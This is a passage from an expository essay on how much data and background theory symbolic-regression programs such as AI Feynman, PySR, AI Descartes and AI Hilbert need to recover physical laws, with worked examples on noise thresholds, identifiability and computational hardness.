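| 10 | 0.0050 | about 5,800 |

Better instruments help a lot when the noise is larger than the signal, but much less once the noise is small. Reducing the noise from a tenth of the signal to a hundredth saves only five measurements.

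These figures are optimistic, because the threshold is an upper bound on the noise. Other formulas are longer than the constant formula but shorter than the true one, and one of them may be preferred to the true one at a lower noise level. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues saw this happen near the threshold, especially in their smaller datasets. The calculation also assumes that the data determine the constants fairly precisely, which is doubtful for ten points and more so for five. With three points the calculation fails, because a formula with three constants can usually pass through all of them, making its error zero and ln s² minus infinity whether the formula is right or wrong. A simpler version of the threshold for large datasets is even less suitable, since it gives 0.47 instead of 0.11 for ten measurements.

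The noise threshold depends on the prior, although the paper describes noise above it as too high for "any method". If a background theory makes the true formula more plausible and cuts the gap from 20 nats to 5, ten measurements are enough at a noise of 0.55, about five times the previous limit. A system that can recall textbook physics has this advantage for any law in the textbooks. More data help only if the rival formulas predict different values for them. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (Pan and Bölcskei, 2026) gives an example of two different wave equations that share a solution.

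### A wrong rule that passed two tests

In the experiments with the Bayesian machine scientist, a fairly short formula really had produced the data. Scientists cannot usually count on that. In 1766 the astronomer Johann Titius described a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode soon made it famous. In astronomical units (the Earth's distance from the Sun), the Titius-Bode rule is

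r = 0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ

with i = 1 for Venus, 2 for the Earth, 3 for Mars, 5 for Jupiter and 6 for Saturn. For Mercury the second term is zero, and the place at i = 4 was empty.

The rule then made two successful predictions. Uranus, discovered in 1781, orbits at 19.2 units, and the rule gives 19.6. In 1801 astronomers found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at 2.77 units, close to the empty place the rule put at 2.8. But for Neptune, discovered in 1846, the rule gives 38.8 units, about 29 percent more than the actual 30.1. The rule had three adjustable numbers and a special case for Mercury, and it was originally fitted to only six planets.

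Statisticians have disagreed about how strongly the planets' distances support the Titius-Bode law. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) recounts two calculations. I. J. Good compared the law with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale, and got odds of between 300 to 1 and 700 to 1 in favour of the law being real. Bradley Efron compared it with planets whose gaps always widen outwards, and got odds of only 8 to 5. Both calculations used the same distances, and most of the difference came from the choice of rival hypothesis.

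Hayes and Tremaine objected that Efron's rival had no physical basis. They generated thousands of random systems of nine planets, discarded those with planets too close together to be stable, and fitted a rule of the same type to the rest. The rule generally fitted these systems about as well as the real one. When the rule could skip one place and ignore up to three planets, it fitted the real system better than the random ones, but astronomers had designed those exceptions for the real system. The exceptions allow 260 different fits for each system, so specifying which one to use takes up to eight bits, and the message must also include the distances of the ignored planets separately.

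The rule did reflect a real tendency. Hayes and Tremaine concluded that stable systems tend to have regularly spaced planets. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) compared planets around other stars with 900 random systems and also concluded that planets influence one another's spacing in the systems that follow such a rule. But a tendency towards regular spacing does not determine where the next planet will be. A learner that minimises description length always finds a best formula among its candidates, even when none of them is a law.

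### The cost of finding the formula

The threshold is calculated as if the learner already had the true formula and all its rivals to compare. A learner without them must first find the true formula, and the difficulty of that search grows much faster than the amount of data needed.

Suppose the learner tests formulas in order of prior probability, and the constant formula has a prior probability of one tenth. If the true formula's log prior is 20 nats lower, at most about five billion formulas can be at least as probable as the true one. Testing them all at a million formulas a second takes about 80 minutes. If the gap doubles to 40 nats, the minimum number of measurements at a noise of 0.1 rises only from 10 to 19, but the search could take 75,000 years. Nineteen measurements may therefore contain enough information to single out the formula, even though a learner that tests formulas one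 by one might not reach it in a practical amount of time.

Cleverer methods can avoid much of this work, but probably not in every case. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that if a method could always find the best formula in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. This class of problems, called NP, includes some that are famously hard.

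Their proof turns an arithmetic puzzle into a table with a single row. The puzzle asks whether certain whole numbers, each used any number of times, can add up to a target. If the numbers are 6, 10 and 15, they become the values of three variables, and the target becomes the output. With addition as the only operation, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits a target of 31 exactly, but no formula fits 29. Any method that always found a perfect formula when one existed would therefore solve every such puzzle, which is known to be as hard as any problem in NP. Allowing arbitrary constants does not make the task easier, because a second row of zeros forces the constant to be zero.

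Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in a different way in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*. They represented the space of formulas as a network and related the search to a known hard problem: finding the tree with the lowest total edge weight that connects certain points when each point can have only a limited number of branches.

These results concern the worst case, and the one in Virgolin and Pissis's proof is very unlike a typical physics problem. It has one observation, many variables, no noise and no penalty for long formulas. The puzzle is easy when the target is small, so the hard examples need numbers with far more digits than any instrument records. Most textbook laws relate a handful of variables in a short formula, and their units and symmetries rule out many candidates in advance. Programs have recovered many such formulas from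 small tables.

Even when the data are sufficient to identify a formula, finding it can be infeasible. Cryptography depends on short programs whose output looks random. A few hundred bits of such output can be enough to identify a 128-bit key, yet nobody knows a practical way to find the key. Goldberg and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic conjectures, no efficient method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate. They expect more restricted tasks to be easier, but whether problems that are hard in the worst case are also hard on typical inputs is a basic open question in the field. The proofs therefore do not establish how hard it would be to find an unfamiliar physical law longer than the textbook ones.

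## Why one record of motion can fit several laws

A law is identifiable if it is the only one, in the class of laws considered, that agrees with the data. This depends on which states the system has passed through and how many kinds of law the class includes. If two laws in the class agree exactly in every observed state, more data from those states cannot separate them, even with perfect instruments and unlimited computing power.

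### One planet, then two

Suppose a learner has a perfect record of the Earth's motion and treats the orbit as a circle. A planet at distance r from the Sun with period T accelerates towards the Sun at

a = 4π²r/T²

If we treat the Earth's orbit as a circle, the Earth's distance from the Sun never changes, and its acceleration toward the Sun is always 0.0059 m/s². A learner that observes only this orbit knows the strength of the Sun's pull at just one distance. An inverse-square law, an inverse-cube law or even a pull that grows with distance will fit, as long as the learner adjusts the constant in front to give 0.0059 m/s². Another thousand years of observation wouldn't help the learner choose between these laws, because the acceleration would stay the same.

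Mars takes 1.881 times as long as the Earth to go round the Sun, at 1.524 times the distance. If its orbit is also a circle, its acceleration is 1.524/1.881², or 0.431 times the Earth's. If the pull weakens as 1/rⁿ, then

n = −ln 0.431 / ln 1.524 = 2.00

This is Newton's exponent, but the learner had to assume a power law to get it. An exponential curve, which drops by the same factor with every extra million kilometres, also passes through both points. For Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, the exponential gives a period of about 67 years, while the inverse square gives the correct 11.9. The calculation also assumes that the Sun would accelerate the Earth and Mars equally if they were at the same distance.

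Because real orbits are slightly elliptical, a planet's distance from the Sun varies. For Mars, it ranges from 1.38 to 1.67 times the Earth's average distance, so a precise record of Mars's motion alone would show how the Sun's pull changes over that range.

### A wave that obeys two equations

The same thing can happen with equations that look nothing alike. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, discuss the Korteweg-De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water:

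u_t + 6u·u_x + u_xxx = 0

Here u is the height of the wave, u_t is its rate of change over time, u_x is its slope, and u_xxx is the third derivative along the direction of travel. One solution is a single hump that moves at speed c and keeps its shape:

u = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct))

where sech² is a smooth bell-shaped curve. But any shape that moves at speed c without changing also satisfies a much simpler one-way wave equation, u_t + c·u_x = 0. A perfect film of the hump therefore fits both equations.

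A film of a second hump with a different height could show which equation governs the motion. In the Korteweg-de Vries equation, a hump moving at speed c has height c/2, so a hump twice as tall travels twice as fast, whereas in the one-way wave equation every wave travels at the same speed.

Scholl and colleagues give a general test for this kind of ambiguity. Write the law as u_t = F(g), where g is the list of quantities the law may use, such as u, u_x and u_xxx. Let V be the class of functions the learner considers, and suppose that adding or subtracting two functions in V always gives another function in V. Then F is the only law in V that fits exactly when

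H(g) = 0 on all the data, for H in V, implies H = 0 everywhere

The law is unique if the only function in the class that is zero on all the observed data is the one that is zero everywhere. If another function H is also zero on the data, then F + H fits the data as well as F does. Conversely, if two different laws F and G both fit, then F − G is zero on the data but not everywhere. For the travelling hump, this difference is c·u_x − 6u·u_x − u_xxx.

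A falling apple provides a simpler example. If someone drops the apple from rest and there is no air, its speed v and the distance d it has fallen always satisfy v² = 2gd. The correct law says that the acceleration is g, but

acceleration = g + k(v² − 2gd)

fits the fall exactly for any value of k, because the bracket is always zero. Throwing the apple downwards instead of dropping it would make the bracket non-zero and rule out the false laws.

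Uniqueness is easier to achieve when the class of allowed laws is small. A linear law is unique exactly when none of the listed quantities is a linear combination of the others. This condition fails for a quantity that grows as eᵗ, which always equals its own rate of change, so a learner cannot tell whether the quantity's acceleration depends on its value or its rate of change. Letting the law use more quantities makes uniqueness harder to achieve. The apple's position is an algebraic function of time, and Scholl and colleagues show that for such motions a polynomial law is never unique if it may use both position and speed.

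### Motion that comes near every state

In *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) ask when a single trajectory is enough to determine the law. They first assume only that the law is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The trajectory must then come arbitrarily close to every state in the region considered. If it misses a small patch, the law could be changed inside that patch without affecting the trajectory. A single swing of a pendulum traces only a closed loop in the plane of angle and angular velocity, so it can't determine the law under this assumption.

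Analytic laws are a smaller class. Near every point, an analytic function equals a convergent power series, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Adding a bump to such a law would make it non-analytic, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a small patch is zero everywhere. In three dimensions, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere can still be zero on a surface, but not on a set with more than two dimensions.

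This answers the question for the Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. The system is chaotic, and its motion approaches a butterfly-shaped set called an attractor, which has infinitely many thin layers and an estimated dimension of 2.06. Because this dimension is greater than two, no non-zero analytic function is zero on the whole attractor, so only one analytic law fits the motion.

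The theorem requires an exact and unbroken record. For any finite table of states, a polynomial that is zero at every state is easy to construct, so infinitely many analytic laws fit the table, even when the states come from the Lorenz system. A learner with sparse observations therefore needs another criterion for choosing between laws, such as a preference for short formulas.

Shumaylov and colleagues also tested the idea on Lorenz-96, a system of 40 variables with an adjustable driving force. They fitted polynomial laws to trajectories of different lengths, then evaluated them on states from a wider range than the training data. The laws began to predict these states well only when the force was strong enough to make the system chaotic. They point out that most benchmarks for equation-finding methods use chaotic systems, so good results on them may not carry over to non-chaotic ones.

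The paper's subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", overstates its theorems. One of its examples, a point spiralling in towards a centre, is not chaotic. Every straight line through the centre crosses the spiral infinitely often, and the crossings converge on the centre. An analytic function that is zero at all the crossings must be zero along the whole line, and therefore everywhere. The small swings of a pendulum with a little friction follow such a spiral, so an exact record of them would determine the law.

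### Why a frictionless pendulum is harder

Without friction, the pendulum conserves energy. Apart from a constant factor, its energy is

E = ½ω² − (g/L) cos θ

where ω is the angular velocity. Throughout any one swing, E stays at some fixed value c, so E − c is zero on all the data without being zero everywhere. The law

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ + k(E − c)

therefore produces exactly the same swing as the true law, whatever the value of k. For a one-metre pendulum released from rest at 60 degrees, c is −4.9. With k = 1, the false law matches this swing perfectly, but it also implies that a pendulum hanging straight down at rest would start to move by itself, with an angular acceleration of 4.9 radians per second squared.

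Recording a second swing with a different energy rules out this false law but not others. If the two energies are c₁ and c₂, adding a multiple of (E − c₁)(E − c₂) to the true law gives another law that fits both swings, because the added term is zero on each. The same method works for any finite number of swings, with one factor for each energy. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that if a system has a nonconstant analytic conserved quantity, no finite set of trajectories can single out its law among all analytic laws.

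Chaos does not remove this obstacle, because a chaotic system can still conserve energy, as a frictionless double pendulum does. In the researchers' test on the Hénon-Heiles system, a simplified model of a star moving through a galaxy, the fitted laws failed on new states however long the trajectory was. Part of the reason is that the search allowed terms up to the fourth power. The energy is a polynomial with terms up to the third power, so the fit could include multiples of E − c. The true law has only linear and quadratic terms, so a search limited to those terms could not have made this particular mistake.

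### What restores uniqueness

A physicist studying a pendulum would normally assume that without friction the force depends on the angle, not the speed. The law then has the form θ″ = f(θ), which excludes the false laws above because they all contain ω. One swing to 60 degrees gives the value of f at every angle from −60 to 60 degrees, and only one analytic function has those values. If f only has to be continuous, the swing doesn't determine its values outside that range.

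Knowing a conservation law in advance can also help if it is informative enough. Shumaylov and colleagues consider a mass on a spring, whose state moves in a circle when position and velocity are in suitable units. Knowing that the state always stays on a circle is not enough, because it might move at a different rate on circles the learner has not seen. If the learner also knows that the speed around each circle equals its radius, one trajectory determines the law of motion. For the pendulum, anyone who knows the complete formula for the energy can derive the equation of motion without any data by setting the energy's rate of change to zero. A conservation law can leave only one possible law of motion because it already contains much of the answer. Some equation-finding programs accept this kind of knowledge as axioms.

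Varied starting conditions work best when the class of possible laws is also restricted. Pan and Bölcskei show that a learner needs trajectories from d independent starting states to guarantee that it can recover any linear law with d variables. Suppose a system consists of two separate cups of tea, and one starts at room temperature. Its temperature never changes, so a learner cannot tell from the record how fast it would cool if it were hot. A particular system may need fewer starting states than the guarantee requires. For example, one small swing of a pendulum is enough to determine a linear law, because the angle and the angular velocity are not proportional to each other.

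For a law with one variable, such as

x′ = x³ + ax² + bx + c

three different starting values are enough to determine a, b and c. In general, a polynomial of degree q whose leading coefficient is one needs at most q starting values. This is true even if the system stays still at all of them, since each value where nothing moves is a root of the polynomial.

If the law can be any analytic function, observing more starting conditions never narrows the options to one law, but it does make the alternatives more complicated. A false pendulum law built in the way described above needs ten brackets to match ten swings with different energies. A learner that prefers short formulas would soon reject it, and one that can choose its own experiments can immediately test a swing for which the remaining laws predict different motions.

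### Incomplete and noisy records

Exact trajectories don't exist in practice, and several papers from 2026 examine what happens without them. Pan and Bölcskei measure how much information it takes to specify a law to a given accuracy. For a linear law with d variables, the number of bits grows as d² times the logarithm of the accuracy. A two-variable law has four coefficients, so making each ten times more precise takes only about 13 extra bits. They also consider a much larger class of one-variable laws, restricted only by a limit on how steeply the rate of change varies with the state. For these laws, each tenfold improvement in accuracy multiplies the number of bits instead of adding to it.

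They also show how errors in the trajectories affect the recovered law. The total error comes from having too few trajectories, inaccurate or widely spaced measurements, and an imperfect fit. For linear laws, the error in the law is at most proportional to this total. For the larger class, the guarantee is weaker when the errors are small, and reducing the error in the law by a factor of ten may require trajectories a hundred times more accurate. Their simulations suggest that this estimate is too pessimistic.

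Noise also makes it hard to check whether a law is unique. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) found in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* that one such test failed at a noise level of only 10⁻⁸.

Often part of the physics is already known. Morina and Holler (2026), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, study systems in which a known equation is missing a term that a neural network must learn from incomplete, noisy measurements. They prove that as the measurements become complete and the noise disappears, the network approaches a single answer. Regularization, a penalty that favours small and smooth functions, selects this answer from all the laws that fit. The selected law reproduces the true motion in the states the system visited. In other states, the penalty determines what the law predicts, so the predictions may be wrong even though the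 answer is unique. The penalty can also affect how much of the motion the model attributes to the known equation and how much to the new term.

In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) prove a similar result for networks that produce written formulas. With complete, noiseless measurements, the network will recover a law that fits if it can express one. To guarantee that this is the true law, they must also assume that the law is identifiable. They cite evidence that this assumption can fail for realistic linear systems in which each variable depends on only a few others.

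## Formulas recovered from small tables of numbers

Symbolic regression is easier from a table of numbers than from a recorded trajectory, because someone has already chosen the variables and the column to explain. The program still needs an efficient way to search for formulas and a criterion for choosing one.

### How the search works

Most programs represent a formula as an expression tree. In the tree for the pendulum formula, T = 2π√(L/g), the top node is a multiplication, with 2π on one branch and a square root on the other. The square root leads to a division node, whose leaves are L and g. Every formula that the allowed operations can produce has a tree, so the program searches for formulas by building and changing trees.

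The number of trees grows quickly with their depth. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, counted the trees their program would have to consider if it used only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. They found 60 at a maximum depth of three, 4,485 at four, and more than ten million at five. For each tree, the program still has to choose the variables and constants.

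Genetic search avoids going through every possible formula. The program starts with a population of random formulas and scores each against the table. It keeps the better formulas and makes new ones from them, either by mutation (changing a square root to a logarithm, for example) or by recombination, which swaps a branch of one formula's tree for a branch of another's. Eureqa, a commercial program, and PySR, a free one, work roughly this way.

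A genetic search works best when a partly correct formula fits better than a wrong one, which is not always the case. For example, the squared distance in the denominator of Newton's law of gravitation predicts the force very badly on its own, so the search may discard it before combining it with the rest of the formula. Udrescu and Tegmark point out that such a search can also get stuck on a formula that is fairly accurate but has the wrong form.

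The program usually returns a list of formulas, each the most accurate it has found for its length. Cornelio and colleagues gave PySR the real distances and periods of the eight planets. The first formula on its list said that the period simply equals the distance. The next three are below, with the distance d in astronomical units and the period converted to days:

| Formula for the period (in thousands of days) | Earth's year | Neptune's year |
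|---|---|---|
| 1.80d | 1,801 days | 54,100 days |
| 0.0691d² | 69 days | 62,400 days |
| √(0.1319d³) | 363 days | 59,800 days |
| Measured | 365 days | 59,800 days |

The formula √(0.1319d³) is Kepler's third law for the solar system, in which the period grows as the 3/2 power of the distance. The longer formulas on the list include the cosine of the planet's distance, which makes no physical sense but improves the fit a little. A common rule is to choose the formula at the "knee" of the list, after which extra length adds little accuracy, and here that rule would favour Kepler's law. Eight rows were enough because the measurements are precise and Neptune is 78 times as far from the Sun as Mercury.

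### Newton's gravitation in AI Feynman

AI Feynman, which Udrescu and Tegmark published in 2020, tries to break a problem into smaller ones before it searches for a formula. It relies on properties that many physical laws share, such as consistent units and symmetry. Its table for Newton's law of gravitation had nine input columns: the constant G, two masses and the three coordinates of each body. The program had to find

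F = G·m₁m₂ / ((x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²)

The program first analyzed the variables' units. G·m₁²/x₁² has units of force, so dividing F by it gives a pure number, which can depend only on other pure numbers. The program therefore replaced the nine inputs with six ratios: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and the four y and z coordinates divided by x₁.

The program then trained a neural network to predict the output from these ratios. Its next tests required outputs for combinations of inputs that were not in the table, and the network estimated them.

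One of these tests looks for symmetry. The program added the same amount to both y ratios and checked whether the network's output changed. It needed the network for this test because a table of random values hardly ever contains two rows that differ in exactly this way. The output stayed the same to within seven times the network's error, so only the difference between the two y ratios mattered. The same was true of the z ratios. Four inputs were left: a, b and the two differences, g and h.

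Another test looks for a way to split the formula into factors. If a function f(x, y) is a product of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, then for any fixed values c₁ and c₂

f(x, y) = f(x, c₂)·f(c₁, y) / f(c₁, c₂)

The network's estimates passed this test when the program separated a from the other inputs. This split the problem into two smaller ones, whose answers are a and 1/((b − 1)² + g² + h²). The program solved the first by fitting a polynomial to the output, and the second by fitting a polynomial to the output's reciprocal, (b − 1)² + g² + h². The whole process took about 100 minutes.

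For many other equations, the final step was a brute-force search. The program wrote formulas as strings of symbols and tried them in order of length. Among those that fitted closely enough, it chose the one with the smallest value of

log₂N + √n · log₂(ε/10⁻¹⁵)

where N is the string's position in the list of strings tried, n is the number of rows and ε is the typical error. This is a description length, except that a true one would multiply the error term by n instead of √n. Udrescu and Tegmark used the smaller weight to favour simple formulas.

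Without the earlier steps, brute force soon becomes impractical. AI Feynman failed to find the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves, because its network was not accurate enough to reveal that the formula splits into factors. Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that brute force would have needed about two years to find this formula, and about 100 times the age of the universe to find another that the program missed.

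### How much data AI Feynman needed

Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program, AI Feynman, on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered all 100, while another program, Eureqa, recovered 71. AI Feynman's score is less impressive than it sounds, because Udrescu and Tegmark had adjusted the program while working on the same equations. After finishing it, they therefore chose 20 harder equations from other physics books. AI Feynman recovered 18 of these and Eureqa recovered 3.

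AI Feynman's lead was much smaller, 67 percent to 49, on a third set made up mostly of arbitrary combinations of functions. Such formulas rarely have the symmetries the program looks for, so its success on textbook physics comes partly from what its designers already knew about physical laws.

Udrescu and Tegmark also tested how little data the program could manage with. They repeatedly cut each table to a tenth of its size until the program failed. In a separate test, they added noise, starting at a millionth of the output's typical size and multiplying it by ten each time. Some of the results were:

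| Formula | Rows needed | Most noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Electric force between two charges, given their distance | 10 | 1% |
| Kinetic energy, given three components of velocity | 10 | 0.01% |
| Distance between two points in a plane | 100 | 0.01% |
| Bell curve with adjustable centre and width | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Gravitational force, given six coordinates | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

Most of the 100 equations could be recovered from only ten rows of data. Those that required the neural network needed between 100 and a million rows, because the network's symmetry tests are reliable only when the network is very accurate.

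The electric and gravitational forces in the table both follow an inverse-square law, but the gravitational force needed 100,000 times as many rows of data. The main difference is that the electric data included a column for the distance between the charges, while the gravitational data had only coordinates, so the program had to discover that the force depended on distance.

The program tolerated little noise. It recovered most of the equations at 0.01 percent noise and almost half at 1 percent. By the description-length estimate, ten measurements can be enough to identify a formula of moderate length even when the noise is about a tenth of the signal's spread. The program therefore often failed to find a formula that the data could still have identified. This is partly because Udrescu and Tegmark set it to return no answer rather than an approximate one, and they did not tune that setting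 for each equation.

### Ten slightly noisy rows

Scientists often have only small tables of data measured with imperfect instruments. Cornelio and colleagues simulated this using 81 of the 100 textbook equations, leaving out those with trigonometric functions. They gave each program ten random rows per equation, with 1 percent noise added.

| Program | Equations recovered, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| AI Descartes (its equation-finding part only) | 49 |
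| PySR | 40 |
| Bayesian machine scientist | 39 |
| AI Feynman | 33 |

The scoring was generous because it counted a program as successful if the true formula was anywhere on its list, even with a slightly wrong constant or power. AI Descartes had 13 of its 49 formulas exactly right, and AI Feynman had none of its 33.

The four programs did well on formulas that only multiply and divide, and badly on almost everything else. All four missed Newton's law of gravitation written in coordinates. They also missed the kinetic energy formula, ½m(v² + u² + w²), which AI Feynman had recovered from ten rows of noise-free data.

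AI Descartes has an advantage with products and ratios because each leaf of its expression trees can be a whole product, such as h·m₁ᵃm₂ᵇrᶜ. An optimisation program chooses the constant h and the whole-number powers together. If the distance r is given, Newton's law of gravitation is a single leaf with powers of 1, 1 and −2.

Even when the right formula is among a program's candidates, a scientist who doesn't know the answer still has to pick it out. Cornelio and colleagues found that the programs they compared very rarely ranked the correct formula first on real data.

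### Checking formulas against a theory

AI Descartes uses a background theory to choose between candidate formulas. After its search has produced them, a theorem prover checks whether each one follows from a set of axioms. If a formula does not follow, the prover can often measure how far its predictions are from those of the theory.

For Kepler's third law, the axioms were Newton's law of gravitation, the formula for centrifugal force, the balance between the two forces, and definitions of the centre of mass, the distance and the period. Together they imply

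p = √(4π²d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂)))

Kepler published his law decades before Newton published the theory that explains it, so the test reverses the historical order. It shows how a theory can help a program choose a formula, but it doesn't show how anyone might discover gravity.

AI Descartes obtained the same formula as PySR, √(0.1319d³), from the data on the eight planets. The formula is accurate to within 0.7 percent for every planet, but it leaves out the masses of the Sun and the planet. The table could not show how these masses matter, because all the planets orbit the same Sun and their own masses are tiny by comparison. The prover widened the range of each variable tenfold, one at a time, and compared the formula with the theory. The formula still worked for larger distances but failed when the masses changed.

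A table of a handful of binary stars, pairs of stars that orbit each other, contained the missing information. With masses in suns, distances in astronomical units and periods in years, one of the candidates was

p = √(d³ / (0.9967m₁ + m₂))

This is Kepler's law with one constant off by a third of a percent. Two other candidates fitted the data better, one with less than half the error, but they were complicated and depended on the masses and the distance in the wrong way. Choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured a wrong formula, while using the theory as well pointed to the right one. But the right formula could be found without the theory, since PySR, which had no axioms, listed the exact form √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)) among its candidates for the same stars.

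The second case was time dilation, the effect in relativity that makes a moving clock run slow. The data were seven measurements with atomic clocks at speeds of up to 36 metres per second. If f₀ is the frequency of a clock at rest and f the frequency of a moving one, the correct formula is

(f − f₀)/f₀ = √(1 − v²/c²) − 1

AI Descartes did not recover the formula for relativistic time dilation, although all the operations in the formula were available to it. Its simplest candidate was −0.00563v², in units of 10⁻¹⁵. This is close to the low-speed approximation of the correct formula, −v²/(2c²), which is −0.00556v² in the same units.

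No program could have done much better from these numbers alone. At 36 metres per second, the clock runs slow by about seven parts in 10¹⁵, and the exact formula differs from the low-speed one by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that effect. Nothing in the table requires a square root or suggests that the speed of light is a limit. The low-speed formula is still useful. The prover confirmed that the candidate stays within 2 percent of Einstein's formula up to 10⁸ metres per second, a third of the speed of light.

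The program could not recover Einstein's formula from the seven clock measurements, but the data were sufficient to reject a rival theory. Cornelio and colleagues replaced the axiom that light always travels at c with a Newtonian one, in which light picks up the speed of the moving clock. The new axioms imply that moving clocks do not slow down, and none of the program's candidate formulas was compatible with them.

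The third case was adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface. The chemist Irving Langmuir assumed that the surface has a fixed number of sites and that each site holds at most one molecule. His theory gives the amount of gas on the surface, q, at pressure p as

q = p / (c₁p + c₂)

where the two constants depend on the gas and the material. From Langmuir's ten measurements of methane on mica, AI Descartes found a formula of this form, and the prover showed that it follows from his axioms for suitable constants. Another candidate had a largest error of 5 percent instead of 13. But at pressures below about 0.4, in the units of the table, this better-fitting formula predicts a negative amount of gas. The lowest pressure in the table was 2.7, so the data could not reveal the mistake.

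But a formula can follow from a theory that does not suit the material. For 17 measurements of a different gas, isobutane, on the mineral silicalite, the formula that followed from Langmuir's axioms was wrong by up to 51 percent. Two other candidates were more accurate and matched a version of the theory with two kinds of site. The prover timed out on both, and the researchers derived them by hand. AI Descartes assumes that its background theory is correct and complete, which scientists working on something new usually can't guarantee.

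### How many data points an axiom is worth

AI Descartes proposes formulas from the data and consults the theory afterwards, so the theory cannot help if the right formula never reaches the list. AI Hilbert, which Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert*, introduced, uses both at once. (Their paper gives AI Feynman's score in the ten-row test as 40 out of 81, but that was PySR's score.)

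AI Hilbert writes everything as polynomials. Each axiom that is an equation has the form h = 0, and the law it is looking for has the form q = 0. If h₁ and h₂ are both zero, then β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ is also zero for any polynomials β₁ and β₂, so every law of this kind follows from the axioms. The program searches for the q that minimises

the sum of |q| over the data + λ × (the distance from q to the nearest law that follows from the axioms)

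where λ sets how much the theory counts relative to the data. If the distance is zero, the polynomials β₁, β₂ and so on are a proof of the law.

In a small example from Cory-Wright and colleagues, the axioms are x² + y² = 2 and y = x³, whose only common solutions in real numbers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Many formulas hold at those two points, and the program has to find x = y from other points on that line. It needed one data point when it used the axioms and preferred small coefficients, two when it used the axioms without that preference, and four with neither.

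They then tested the program on Kepler's third law with axioms removed, using simulated data without noise. With all five axioms, the program needs no data, because the law follows from them. It needed at least 46 data points when only the axiom for the centre of mass, m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, was missing, and at least 71 when all five were. In both tests, the program went abruptly from failing to recovering the law exactly once it had enough points. The wrong polynomials it found with fewer points still fitted the data almost perfectly.

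Cory-Wright and colleagues conclude that it takes 46 extra data points to make up for removing the centre-of-mass axiom and 71 to make up for removing the whole theory. The effects of removing axioms are not additive, because removing the other four as well requires only 25 more points. The researchers explain that the centre-of-mass axiom, multiplied by its accompanying polynomial in the proof, is about as complicated as Kepler's law itself, so without it most of the law has to come from the data.

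The number of data points needed also depends on the program. A polynomial of degree four in two masses, two distances and a period can have up to 126 terms, and AI Hilbert penalizes extra terms only mildly. PySR, which penalized long formulas much more strongly and had the total distance already in its table, found an equivalent law from a handful of real binary stars. The figure of 71 points therefore applies to AI Hilbert and this kind of data, and Kepler's law can be recovered from far fewer.

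In some simpler problems, mathematicians have proved how much data a piece of knowledge can replace. Suppose someone has to fill in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns from a random sample of its entries. Without background knowledge, they need all million entries. If they know that every row is a multiple of the same row, then under suitable conditions they need a number of entries proportional to n log n, where n is the number of rows. For this table, n log n is about 7,000.

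An axiom rules out every law that contradicts it, including laws that agree with all the available data. Cory-Wright and colleagues compare it to infinitely many observations of a restricted kind, since it does nothing to separate the laws that remain. Their time-dilation test shows how useful this can be. AI Hilbert received the relativistic axioms and the Newtonian one about light, and had to leave out one of the two that conflicted. The same clock measurements that had failed to reveal Einstein's formula to AI Descartes were enough to make this choice, and AI Hilbert then derived

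c²f² = f₀²(c² − v²)

which is Einstein's formula in polynomial form. The square root came from the axioms, and the data only had to settle a question with two possible answers.

AI Hilbert needs no data when it has a complete theory. Using Kepler's law and a simplified form of general relativity as axioms, it derived the formula for gravitational-wave power that AI Feynman had missed. The calculation took about four hours, nearly all of it spent setting up the problem. On a set of 17 problems that included this one, AI Hilbert recovered every law. The equation-finding part of AI Descartes recovered 12, PySR 10, the Bayesian machine scientist 9 and AI Feynman 7. But only AI Hilbert received the axioms, so the comparison reflects the value of a theory more than the quality of the programs.

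The theory's value depends on whether it covers the case being studied. AI Hilbert can tolerate some false axioms if the data conflict with them, but it cannot derive a law when the necessary principles are missing unless the data supply the missing information.

### What the tests supply in advance

In these tests, people had already done part of the scientist's work. AI Feynman's tables had a column for every variable in the formula and no irrelevant columns, and a second table listed the units. In the terms used for the pendulum, the programs recovered the form and constants after a person had supplied the concepts.

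The tables also used convenient numbers. Udrescu and Tegmark usually drew each input at random from between 1 and 5, even constants of nature such as G or the speed of light. According to Cory-Wright and colleagues, Matsubara and colleagues objected in 2022 that these values are far from any that scientists could observe. Matsubara's group proposed a benchmark called SRSD, which samples the variables from more realistic ranges.

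Two examples from relativity show how much the range of the data matters. AI Feynman recovered the formula for the mass of a moving object, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), from ten rows in which the speed v was a sizeable fraction of the speed of light c. Time dilation involves the same square root, but in the real clock data v was at most about a ten-millionth of c, so the square root's effect was too small to detect.

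Familiar equations became a more serious problem when researchers began using language models for symbolic regression, because such a model may simply recall an equation from a textbook. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that high scores on older benchmarks, including SRSD, may partly reflect memorisation. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) describes one approach, in which the language model repeatedly suggests forms for the equation and a separate program fits the coefficients. In another approach, the model builds a library of concepts described in words, which guides a genetic search.

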